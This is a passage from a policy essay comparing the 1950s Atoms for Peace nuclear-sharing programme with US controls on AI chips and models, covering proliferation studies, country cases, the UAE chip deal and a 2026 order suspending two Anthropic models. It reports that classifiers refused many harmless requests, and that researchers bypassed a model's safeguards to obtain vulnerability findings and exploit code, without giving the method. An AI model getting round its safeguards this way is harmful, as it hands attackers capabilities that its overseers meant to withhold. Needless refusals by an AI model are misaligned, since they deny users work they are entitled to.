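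Sweden is his best example of a government that had something to lose. In the late 1940s its planners wanted power reactors that would also make plutonium for weapons. But the heavy water for the reactors came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have gone against the spirit of the two countries' agreement. A reprocessing plant would not have paid for itself as a civilian project until 1975. By 1963 Swedish officials had worked out that ordinary water and American enriched uranium would be cheaper, though using them meant accepting American inspection and producing plutonium less suited to bombs. The United States kept the price of that uranium low, partly to encourage such choices. Sweden had other reasons to give up its weapons plans, but by then it could no longer build a bomb without damaging its electricity plans.

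France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired weapons while they had energy programmes. Miller points out that the United States did not threaten France and that it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan to pursue other goals. South Africa expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid, whatever it did about the bomb. His argument therefore depends on the supplier being willing to punish. He also concedes that 15 countries with energy programmes built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and some of them could now build a bomb fairly quickly.

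Critics of nuclear exports emphasize the reactors themselves. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, lists Taiwan, South Korea, France and South Africa among the countries whose weapons ambitions grew out of a "peaceful" reactor (Sokolski (2024), in *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*). Miller's dates contradict this for power reactors, since all four countries began building them after starting weapons work. Sokolski has a better case if research reactors count, because Taiwan and South Korea had small American ones by the early 1960s. But he leaves out the countries that had such reactors and never sought a bomb, so his list can't show how dangerous the reactors were.

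Miller's result and Fuhrmann's may both be correct. Research reactors and training attract little attention, and a government loses little if the supplier withdraws them, whereas a power station makes it dependent on foreign fuel for decades. In that case, Miller's reassuring result would not apply to research reactors and training, which were what Atoms for Peace mainly supplied in the 1950s.

### Who asks for help, and who gets it

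All these studies face a selection problem, because governments that already want weapons may seek civilian help first. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 want a bomb. Eight of them ask for civilian help because it will be useful later, and 32 of the other 90 ask because they need electricity or medical isotopes. Suppose also that help has no effect, so only the ten countries that wanted a bomb start a weapons programme. Eight of the 40 countries with help start one, or 20 percent, compared with two of the 60 without, or about 3 percent. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that help had made weapons programmes six times as likely.

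Suppliers also choose their customers, and Fuhrmann's research suggests this is a serious problem for his conclusion. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that concern about proliferation explained little about who received nuclear help. Fuhrmann argues that suppliers use it to strengthen allies and countries that share their enemies. But a country with dangerous enemies is also more likely to want a bomb. His dissertation found that countries pursuing weapons were more likely than others to receive nuclear technology.

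Fuhrmann adjusts for security threats and relies on the order of events, supported by short case studies of India and Pakistan. The adjustment covers only threats that a researcher can measure, such as past military disputes, and misses a leader's private fears. The order of events can also mislead, because a government may plan for a bomb years before it starts any work that historians can date.

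Brown and Kaplow studied the start of weapons programmes separately from their continuation. Fuel-related aid was higher as much as three years before countries started programmes, though the evidence for an increase that early was weak. This suggests that aid contributed to some decisions to start. Aid did not show the same pattern before decisions to continue, so governments with programmes under way may simply have been asking for useful aid. Brown and Kaplow also adjusted for how many other projects a country had with the agency, in case some governments were interested in nuclear technology generally.

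Miller compares each year's reactors with the weapons programmes that started the following year. He also considers the opposite bias, that suppliers may have refused reactors to the most dangerous countries and so made reactors look safer than they are. He finds that such refusals succeeded only in Libya, which was already seeking a bomb. He accepts that hidden differences between countries may still bias the results, since nobody can assign reactors at random.

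Since 2020, some researchers have looked for benefits as well as risks. The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons has argued that American nuclear help encouraged countries to commit to the NPT. If she is right, researchers need to be careful when they adjust for treaty membership, because doing so would remove from their estimates one way that help might reduce the risk. Miller left treaty membership out of his main analysis because energy programmes might also affect weapons work through the treaty.

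### Israel: Soreq and Dimona

Only one of Israel's two reactors came from Atoms for Peace. The United States supplied this 5-megawatt research reactor at Soreq, south of Tel Aviv, and it started in 1960. American inspectors checked it, and the IAEA later took over. Its fuel was highly enriched, so it made hardly any plutonium. By the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 estimates, a reactor of this size and type would need more than 6,000 years to make enough for one bomb.

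France agreed in 1957 to help build Israel's other reactor, at Dimona in the Negev desert. It ran on natural uranium and heavy water, and its official power was 24 megawatts. Running at that power 70 percent of the time, it would make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, but many outside experts think Israel ran it at higher power. The French company that later sold reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan built one underground at Dimona. Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water in return for a promise of peaceful use, similar to the one Canada and the United States had accepted from India.

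American intelligence learned about Dimona only after construction had begun, and American officials pressed Israel to allow visits. Teams went there several times in the 1960s but did not find the reprocessing plant. By most accounts, Israel had its first crude weapons by the June 1967 war. It has never confirmed that it has any.

American help probably aided the Dimona project somewhat, since Israeli scientists trained at American laboratories and gained experience running Soreq. But France supplied nearly everything that Israel could not have obtained under its American agreement. The statistical studies would record this history differently. The 1955 agreement counts as civilian help in Fuhrmann's study, and the French plant counts as sensitive help in Kroenig's. Miller classifies Israel as a country that sought a bomb without an energy programme.

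### Pakistan: an American reactor and Dutch centrifuges

Pakistan also had a 5-megawatt American research reactor near Islamabad, which started in 1965 and was inspected by the IAEA. Pakistani engineers trained in the United States and elsewhere. One of them, Munir Ahmad Khan, studied at Argonne and then worked for the IAEA. He took charge of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission in 1972, soon after India defeated Pakistan, when the country's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided to seek a bomb. A Canadian-built power station at Karachi began operating that December under IAEA inspection.

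None of these reactors made the material for Pakistan's first bombs. A. Q. Khan (no relation to Munir Khan) came home from the Netherlands at the end of 1975 with lists of suppliers and copies of centrifuge designs belonging to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment business. Pakistan then bought parts from European companies, whose governments controlled exports of whole centrifuges better than exports of components. It was producing highly enriched uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad, by the mid-1980s. According to Miller, China had given Pakistan enough of this uranium for a few bombs in the early 1980s.

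The Dutch government never agreed to supply Pakistan, so none of the four studies would count the most important transfer as assistance. Only Fuhrmann's would count the American research reactor, which contributed much less. Civilian help did contribute to the weapons programme, however. Munir Khan's commission, with its foreign-trained staff, prepared the uranium gas for the centrifuges and worked on the weapon design. A former IAEA inspector also told Brown and Kaplow that all the uranium in the programme came from sources that the agency had helped to develop.

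Canada stopped supplying the Karachi reactor in 1976, when Pakistan refused the stricter conditions Canada set after India's nuclear test. The reactor was not contributing to Pakistan's weapons programme. Pakistan learned to make the fuel itself and kept the reactor running under inspection, so the cutoff left the country more self-sufficient.

### The six countries compared

| Country | What others supplied | Inspection | Other sources | Outcome |
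|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 40-megawatt reactor, heavy water, reprocessing designs, training; later a power station at Tarapur | None from outside at the reactor, only a promise; full inspection at Tarapur | Britain, France, West Germany; its own engineers | Test in 1974 with plutonium from the reactor; declared weapons in 1998 |
| Israel | 5-megawatt American reactor, training | American, then IAEA; only arranged American visits at Dimona | France for the plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant, Norway for heavy water | Undeclared weapons by the late 1960s |
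| Pakistan | 5-megawatt American reactor, Canadian power station, training | IAEA at both reactors; none at the enrichment plant | Stolen Dutch designs, European parts, Chinese uranium | Own bomb material by the mid-1980s; tests in 1998 |
| Iran | 5-megawatt American reactor, training; later a Russian power station | IAEA, but only of what Iran declared | A. Q. Khan's network, China, Argentina | No known weapon; a large stock of 60 percent uranium that inspectors can't locate |
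| Taiwan | 40-megawatt Canadian reactor, American power stations, training | IAEA, with American visits | European companies, which American pressure blocked | Closed the Canadian reactor in 1988; no weapon |
| South Korea | American and Canadian power reactors, training | IAEA | France, until the deal collapsed in 1976 | Gave up the reprocessing plant; no weapon |

The amount of civilian help does not explain these outcomes. Taiwan and South Korea received far more than Israel, but neither has a bomb. Israel, Pakistan and Iran each received an American research reactor of the same power, and their programmes had very different results. India and Taiwan had the same model of Canadian reactor, but Taiwan had accepted inspection and was much more vulnerable to American pressure.

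The clearest difference among recipient countries is whether they obtained the means to produce fissile material outside the original supplier's control. India built its own reprocessing plant from purchased designs, France provided one for Israel, and Pakistan and Iran obtained centrifuge technology through A. Q. Khan. The United States stopped Taiwan and South Korea from buying reprocessing plants.

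The United States could do so because the likely sellers were its allies and both governments depended on it for their security as well as for reactors. Pakistan depended on the United States too, but in the 1980s Washington put the war in Afghanistan first. Israel got its plant from France before the United States had a settled policy of punishing friendly countries that sought weapons.

Inspections mattered mainly at the plants they covered. Nobody has shown that any of these six countries made a bomb with material from an inspected reactor. India's first device used plutonium from a reactor that no outsider had the right to inspect. But the inspections at Soreq and near Islamabad did not stop work elsewhere, and inspectors in Iran missed a secret enrichment programme for years.

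The table includes only countries that did weapons work, and all of them feared a hostile neighbour, so it can't show the risk of supplying a country with no such enemy. Iran also fits poorly with any explanation based on supply, because it has had the means of production for more than twenty years without building a known weapon. Its decision to stop organised weapons work in 2003, the 2015 agreement and two rounds of bombing probably all contributed to this.

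## Foreign use of American AI models, and the cut-off of June 2026

Most foreign users of American AI models never receive a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to a data centre where the developer, or a cloud company working with it, keeps the weights and runs the model, and they get back only the answers. This is like buying isotopes from the supplier's own reactor, because the user has nothing left to run if the supplier cuts off access.

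The supplier can also watch its customers more closely than the IAEA can watch a reactor. The American developer Anthropic runs smaller AI systems called classifiers alongside its best models to block dangerous requests. For Fable 5, released in June 2026, it set them strictly enough to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. But classifiers can't easily distinguish attackers from defenders, since both may ask a model to find the weak points in a program. The consultants who drew up the American plan of 1946 similarly worried that inspectors would have to guess the intentions of people running a lawful plant.

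Hosted access also lets a rival developer copy some of a model's ability without seeing the weights. The rival collects the model's answers and trains its own model on them, a method called distillation.

### Chips and data centres

A country that wants to run or train models within its borders needs advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the United States controls their export. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 exporters needed a licence to ship these chips to about 40 countries, and to companies based in China and other embargoed countries wherever those companies operated.

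A supplier has less control over a chip after delivery than over a reactor. A reactor needs new fuel every few years, but a chip keeps working until it breaks, so a supplier that regrets a sale can only refuse the next one. That threat gives the supplier some leverage, since each generation of chips is much faster than the last.

Chinese companies that could not import the chips could still rent them over a network from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies from China, Macau and other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance",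 or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A company could still train a capable model within that limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in late 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a variant of the H100. On 750 chips, which provide 18,000 chip-hours a day, the same run would take about five months. A company could shorten this by renting from several data centres, because the limit covers a group of centres only if they are linked. Leading models now need far more computing than V3 did, so the limit is more of an obstacle to a company trying to match them.

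The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. If a data centre later begins serving Chinese companies above the limit, its operator needs a licence, and operators who were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. If the centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

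This is a kind of accounting, but private companies do most of it. It has no equivalent of the IAEA's seals and cameras, and a customer can hide its Chinese owner more easily than a government can hide a fuel assembly. The Commerce Department seems to have had similar doubts, because it also required licences to export chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there would pass them on. It exempted American companies that report their shipments. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that the department may add more countries.

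### The arrangement with the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has some of the most generous terms. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI partnership and a plan for a very large data-centre campus. G42, a state-backed Emirati company, would build it, and American cloud companies would use much of it. The White House said the Emirates had promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

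At first each large shipment of chips needed its own licence. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped that requirement for G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies operating in the UAE. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) names Amazon, Apple and xAI among those that benefit. Other Emirati buyers still need licences for the best chips. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, the same rule eased exports of satellites, military equipment and some items for civil nuclear power, giving the UAE a status that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has.

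The Emirates earned their access mainly by being a useful ally, and most of what they gave in return was unrelated to AI. They had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. They had also carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped to keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. When it announced the change, the Commerce Department cited the country's role in the war as a reason. In 1955, by contrast, Israel had to promise peaceful use, keep records, report every year and return the fuel.

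One check is that the worldwide limit on serving Chinese companies also applies to G42's data centres. Another is that G42 and Core42 will lose their status in April 2027 unless the department renews it or they become American companies. The long rule covers that last condition in 17 words. Specialists in export control told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen anything like it and didn't know how a company would meet it. If the two governments have agreed on inspections, they have said little about them in public.

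The expiry date gives Washington some leverage, but not over chips that G42 installs before then. American ownership would give it more, since American courts and prosecutors could act against the company directly. The Emirates would have the buildings and the power supply, while Americans would own the business inside. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. If it did, the Emirati government would lose its best claim to be an AI power in its own right.

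Critics doubt that the department judged the case on security alone. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser, controls G42. Days before Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. The rule also promises a favourable review of chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati investment firm that had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion deal, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testify about it. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

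Whatever the motive, Washington may find the Emirates as hard to cut off as it found Pakistan in the 1980s.

### Selling complete packages

The Trump administration wants other countries to buy as much American AI as possible. In July 2025, its AI Action Plan called for exporting complete systems, and Executive Order 14320 directed the Commerce Department to organise these exports. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the terms.

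A group of companies must offer all five layers of a working system: chips and data centres, data handling, models, security, and applications such as software for hospitals. If at least 51 percent of the hardware's value is American, the department presumes that the hardware meets the American-content test. The model's owner must normally be at least 51 percent American. A group may include an open-weight model from a friendly country if an American company adapts and supports it, but not one from a Chinese developer.

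The department had received 78 applications by the end of June 2026. On 16 November it named 33 groups under 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. By then the administration had renamed the programme American SI Exports, for "Super Intelligence". The Next Web's *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) reported that American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers, and that the groups will get faster export licence reviews and help in seeking federal finance. Selection does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer. Companies have also been able to apply for support on a single deal since 30 November, without offering all five layers.

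The federal help resembles Eisenhower's offer to pay half the cost of a research reactor, but its conditions fall mostly on the sellers. The call asks applicants about security, export law and possible end users, and does not ask foreign buyers to accept inspection or refrain from building their own models. The aim is to keep Chinese technology out of foreign markets, and applicants have to describe the foreign competition they would face.

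Before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The worry is fair, since foreign governments already know Microsoft well. The programme could make more difference where a buyer is choosing between American and Chinese equipment and needs a loan.

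### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strict classifiers and was available to anyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to immediately suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

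This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm also noted that many companies had connected their own software to Anthropic's models, and that some of this software switched automatically to the newest model. If a foreign employee in Ohio used such a tool, the company might be exporting the model without knowing it.

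The letter did not explain the security concern. According to Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit one. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by responding recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

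Anthropic complied but objected the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company argued that the bypass was narrow, that every developer's safeguards had similar weaknesses, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but under a law with a clear and fair procedure.

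Anthropic's strongest evidence came from later tests. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If these results are right, the order withheld no capability in this instance that a foreign attacker couldn't already get by downloading a model. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but outsiders can repeat the comparison because all the other models were available.

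The government had a better argument than the one example suggests. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with safeguards, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Three days after the launch, officials could not rule out that a bypass that unlocked a little would unlock much more. That would justify taking the model offline for testing, but it does not explain a ban by nationality, which would have let an American criminal use the bypass and stopped a hospital in Denmark from using the model at all.

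### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still working with the government to extend access to them.

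Lutnick said an export licence would no longer be necessary. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own account is more specific. It promised to:

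- give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards;
- tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work with competitors on a voluntary security standard.

It also trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers it.

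All these conditions applied to the developer. Foreign users had broken no promises when they lost the model, and they made none to get it back. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

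No general rule on foreign use of hosted models appears to have followed. The November rule deals with chips and computing power, and it formally scrapped a January 2025 regulation that would have put some model weights on the export control list. The Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that regulation. So a foreign customer can't look up in advance what would cause the United States to cut off a model, and another order could come by letter on a Friday afternoon, as the first one did.

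The case also shows that hosted access can end much faster than a supply of reactor fuel. When the United States stopped supplying Iran's research reactor after 1979, the reactor kept its fuel and Iran had years to find another supplier. Fable 5 stopped for everyone the same day. The threat of such a sudden cut-off is powerful, but it also gives recipients an early reason to look for an alternative that nobody can switch off.

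### The reaction of allies

The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesman for technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). He said the risk was shared and the episode was another reason for Europe to depend less on foreign technology. Hsiao (2026), in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, reported a wider push for "sovereign AI", meaning systems a country can run under its own control.

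The immediate loss was small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) observed that the models had been available for only three days, so probably no European company had built its business on them. The Dutch publication still considered the warning unprecedented, because it showed that a foreign government could end a software service with a single decision.

European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* agreed that the cut-off was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck, of the Technical University of Berlin, wanted Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Gitta Kutyniok, of LMU Munich, called for a joint effort like the one that created the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thought that Europe could not compete with models like Mythos. He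 proposed that it secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

The nuclear record partly supports each side. A contract alone is weak protection, since the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur reactors despite a thirty-year contract. Investment seems to work better. South Korea is using $350 billion of investment to reopen the question of enrichment, and the Emirates' pledges helped them get chips. But Europe would have to keep giving Washington something it wanted enough to maintain access.

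It would take Europe a long time to build its own models. Jonas Geiping, of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, said that the French developer Mistral had fallen far behind in the past two years and that Europe lacked large data centres and the power stations to run them. A European model a year or two behind the American ones could still be worth having as a reserve, like the IAEA's uranium in Kazakhstan, which would keep one reactor running for a while.

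### The Chinese alternatives

Countries that are not American allies have less to bargain with. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad 2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, describes American expertise, nuclear and now digital, as something that Washington leases and can always take back. It argues that a Pakistani university or a Nigerian finance company that builds on an American model has only a licence, and cannot plan around rules that a single memo can change. The complaint about memos is fair, since in 2025 the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and allowed them again within months in return for a share of the revenue. The comparison with nuclear sanctions is weaker, because the United States cut off aid to Pakistan for building a bomb, after years of warnings.

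China has made its own offer to such countries. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation at a conference in Shanghai. By Ahmad's account, 29 countries have signed on as founding members, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. At 1,000 a year, that is far more than the American reactor school at Argonne gave foreigners in its first two years, though a seminar on AI may involve much less than a course in reactor engineering. At a summit in India in February 2026, by contrast, the White House's technology chief, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI and favoured deals with one country at a time.

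For most users, China's more important offer is its open-weight models. Anyone can download one, run it on their own machines and alter it, and neither Beijing nor the company that made it can turn it off. The developer gives up the controls that Anthropic used in June and cannot see what people ask downloaded copies, block their requests or correct faults in those copies. A skilled user can also remove the safeguards with a little more training. American officials evidently take the competition seriously, since they have barred Chinese open-weight models from the packages they promote. Chinese equipment makers such as Huawei have also expanded in Europe and Latin America, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*.

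How well these models can replace American ones depends on how far they lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The lag on a particular task may be very different. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, but nobody has shown that it could do the harder work for which Anthropic restricted Mythos 5. If the lag stays near seven months, withholding an American model delays foreign users by less than a year, and a determined attacker by about as long.

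A recipient that downloads the weights still depends on others for the next version and for the chips to run it. Matthias Hein, of the University of Tübingen, warned that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing their weights. If Chinese developers stopped, the models already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind each year.

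## Proposals to share frontier AI on the same pattern

Since 2024, several writers have proposed a bargain over frontier AI that is closer to Eisenhower's, in which foreign governments would get access in exchange for promises. Some want recipients to regulate the AI companies on their own soil, while others want them to support the supplier's foreign policy or give up building rival models.

### Safety rules in exchange for chips

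*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), by a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, is the proposal closest in name to the 1953 Atoms for Peace plan. It proposes a group led by the United States and its democratic allies and open to most countries that accept its terms. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, to common standards aimed only at catastrophes such as an engineered disease or the loss of control over an AI system. The countries that gain most from AI would share the gains, especially with poorer members. Members would also coordinate export controls so that countries outside the group could not build or obtain dangerous models.

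Poorer members could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training, and cash. O'Keefe thinks these countries should help draft the terms from the start, partly because many of them feel that the IAEA has delivered less help than it promised. If a member ignored the safety rules, the group could expel it and cut off its access to chips and models.

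In this scheme, chips play the role that highly enriched uranium plays in nuclear controls. The threat to withhold them was credible in 2024 because the United States and its allies accounted for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, by O'Keefe's figures. The Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

O'Keefe also saw that the bargain could fail if a government accepted chips and model weights, then left the group and kept them, much as India kept CIRUS and its plutonium. Hosted access and reserved computing power in the supplier's data centres would be the safest things to offer, because the recipient would have nothing to keep, but they would also make the recipient most dependent on the supplier.

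Members could still build their own frontier models if they followed the rules. The plan would therefore try to make rival programmes inside the group safe, whereas the international ownership proposed in 1946 would have prevented them.

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a stricter condition in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Countries could import advanced chips only if an International AI Agency had certified how they regulate AI companies.

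Regulation would apply to training runs above a threshold, which governments at the time mostly put at 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company would have to notify its government before such a run, submit a risk assessment later, protect the weights from theft and let auditors check its data centres. Eventually regulators would decide whether it could release the model. The agency would both check that governments were enforcing these rules and promote research and access, a dual role like the IAEA's.

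A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would track the chips. Belfield would start with a registry that gives each chip an identity number, then add random audits and eventually security features built into the chips. He would also have the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with companies, and bring in the remaining projects later.

Belfield's proposal puts inspection first, unlike the American nuclear agreements of the 1950s. But the agency he proposes does not exist, and most countries can already buy advanced chips without promising to regulate anyone, so his agreement would begin by restricting that access.

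### Support for a coalition, and access in exchange for restraint

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, slow its adversaries' access to them, and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy, an offer he compared loosely to Atoms for Peace. Under his plan, adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same terms.

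Amodei's comparison fits the American aims of 1955, when officials wanted to strengthen the "free world" and keep the Soviet Union from exploiting atomic energy. But he says little about inspection or what recipients could do with the models, so the comparison leaves out most of what made the nuclear agreements more than foreign aid. A government might reasonably wonder whether it would lose its AI if the coalition disliked an election result.

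A narrower bargain would exchange monitored access to a restricted model for one specific promise, such as protecting weights from theft or not training models above a certain size. The supplier might provide a model a generation or two old, or one that only designs drugs, and could limit the model's speed, block some subjects and watch for misuse.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends a mild version, in which the United States helps other countries get useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing, without asking for any promise in return. This resembles the American policy of keeping enriched uranium cheap, which helped persuade Sweden in the 1960s that reactors suited to making plutonium were not worth the money.

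It is harder to get an explicit promise of restraint in exchange for access. A government that closes its AI programme loses researchers and experience that would take years to replace, while the supplier can end the access in an afternoon. The recipient is therefore likely to demand something that the supplier can't take back. Rewards for restraint also go to governments that have a programme to give up, so they may encourage others to start one. Iran had little civilian use for its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, but the stock was valuable in bargaining before the 2015 nuclear deal.

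### Four ways of sharing

These proposals use "access" to mean quite different things. The table compares three forms of access with a 1950s research reactor supplied on terms like those Israel accepted.

| | 1950s research reactor | Hosted access | Chips in a foreign data centre | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient holds | The reactor; the fuel is on loan | Only the model's answers | The chips, if a local company owns the centre | A complete copy of the model |
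| What it learns | How to run a reactor and handle radioactive material | How to use the model, and enough from its answers to train an imitation | How to run large data centres and, if it has the staff, how to train models | How the model is built and how to alter it |
| Whether the supplier can withdraw it | Future fuel, yes; the rest only with the recipient's help | Yes, the same day | Future chips and support, yes; installed chips, no | No |
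| How anyone detects misuse | Records and visits, later seals and cameras | The developer can examine every request | Exporters and operators check who the customers are | The developer can't; others may notice the results |
| Who else supplies it | Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union | Other American developers, Chinese developers, Mistral in France | Chinese chip makers such as Huawei, with less capable chips | Several Chinese developers, Mistral |

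Hosting an AI model gives the supplier more control than it ever had over a reactor, while releasing the weights gives it none. For the recipient, access is more secure with released weights. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep using it whatever the US government decides, while one that relies on a hosted model depends on both a company and a government.

Supervision of hosted access also covers only people who accept it. If a developer blocks an attacker, the attacker can download an open-weight model with no filter, provided it is good enough for the task. The United States faced the same limit on its influence when customers could buy reactors from the Soviet Union without inspection.

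Chips abroad resemble the Canadian reactors in India and Taiwan because they are equipment that can be used to make other things. A data centre's owner can switch from running a model that answers a bank's questions to training a new model without new hardware. Some new uses might be legitimate, so a supplier would need to know what the data centre is being used for as well as where it is.

### The missing line between civil and military

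*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those on an "IAEA for AI" also stress how different the two technologies are. Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, still defends the comparison because it supplies a vocabulary for strategic problems and warnings about what fails, and shows that governments once took seriously ideas as radical as international ownership. Most of the objections below are to copying the nuclear institutions, which requires the analogy to hold more closely than these uses do.

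Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear controls depend on a clear line between civilian and military use. A country can run power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium, so it can promise to do neither. AI has no such line, because a system that helps a chemist design a medicine might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

These proposals draw the line between civilian and military nuclear technology more sharply than engineers would. Enriching uranium to 4 percent for a power station takes most of the work needed to enrich it to 90 percent, and several countries have reprocessed fuel for civilian purposes. The 20 percent limit came from an approximate formula for a small bomb and a judgement about how much effort a recipient would make. Suppliers could set a limit for AI in the same way, based on either how much computing a company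 used to train a model or what the model can do in tests.

Computing is easier to measure. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. Over 100 days it completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 chips, which a developer would have to assemble deliberately.

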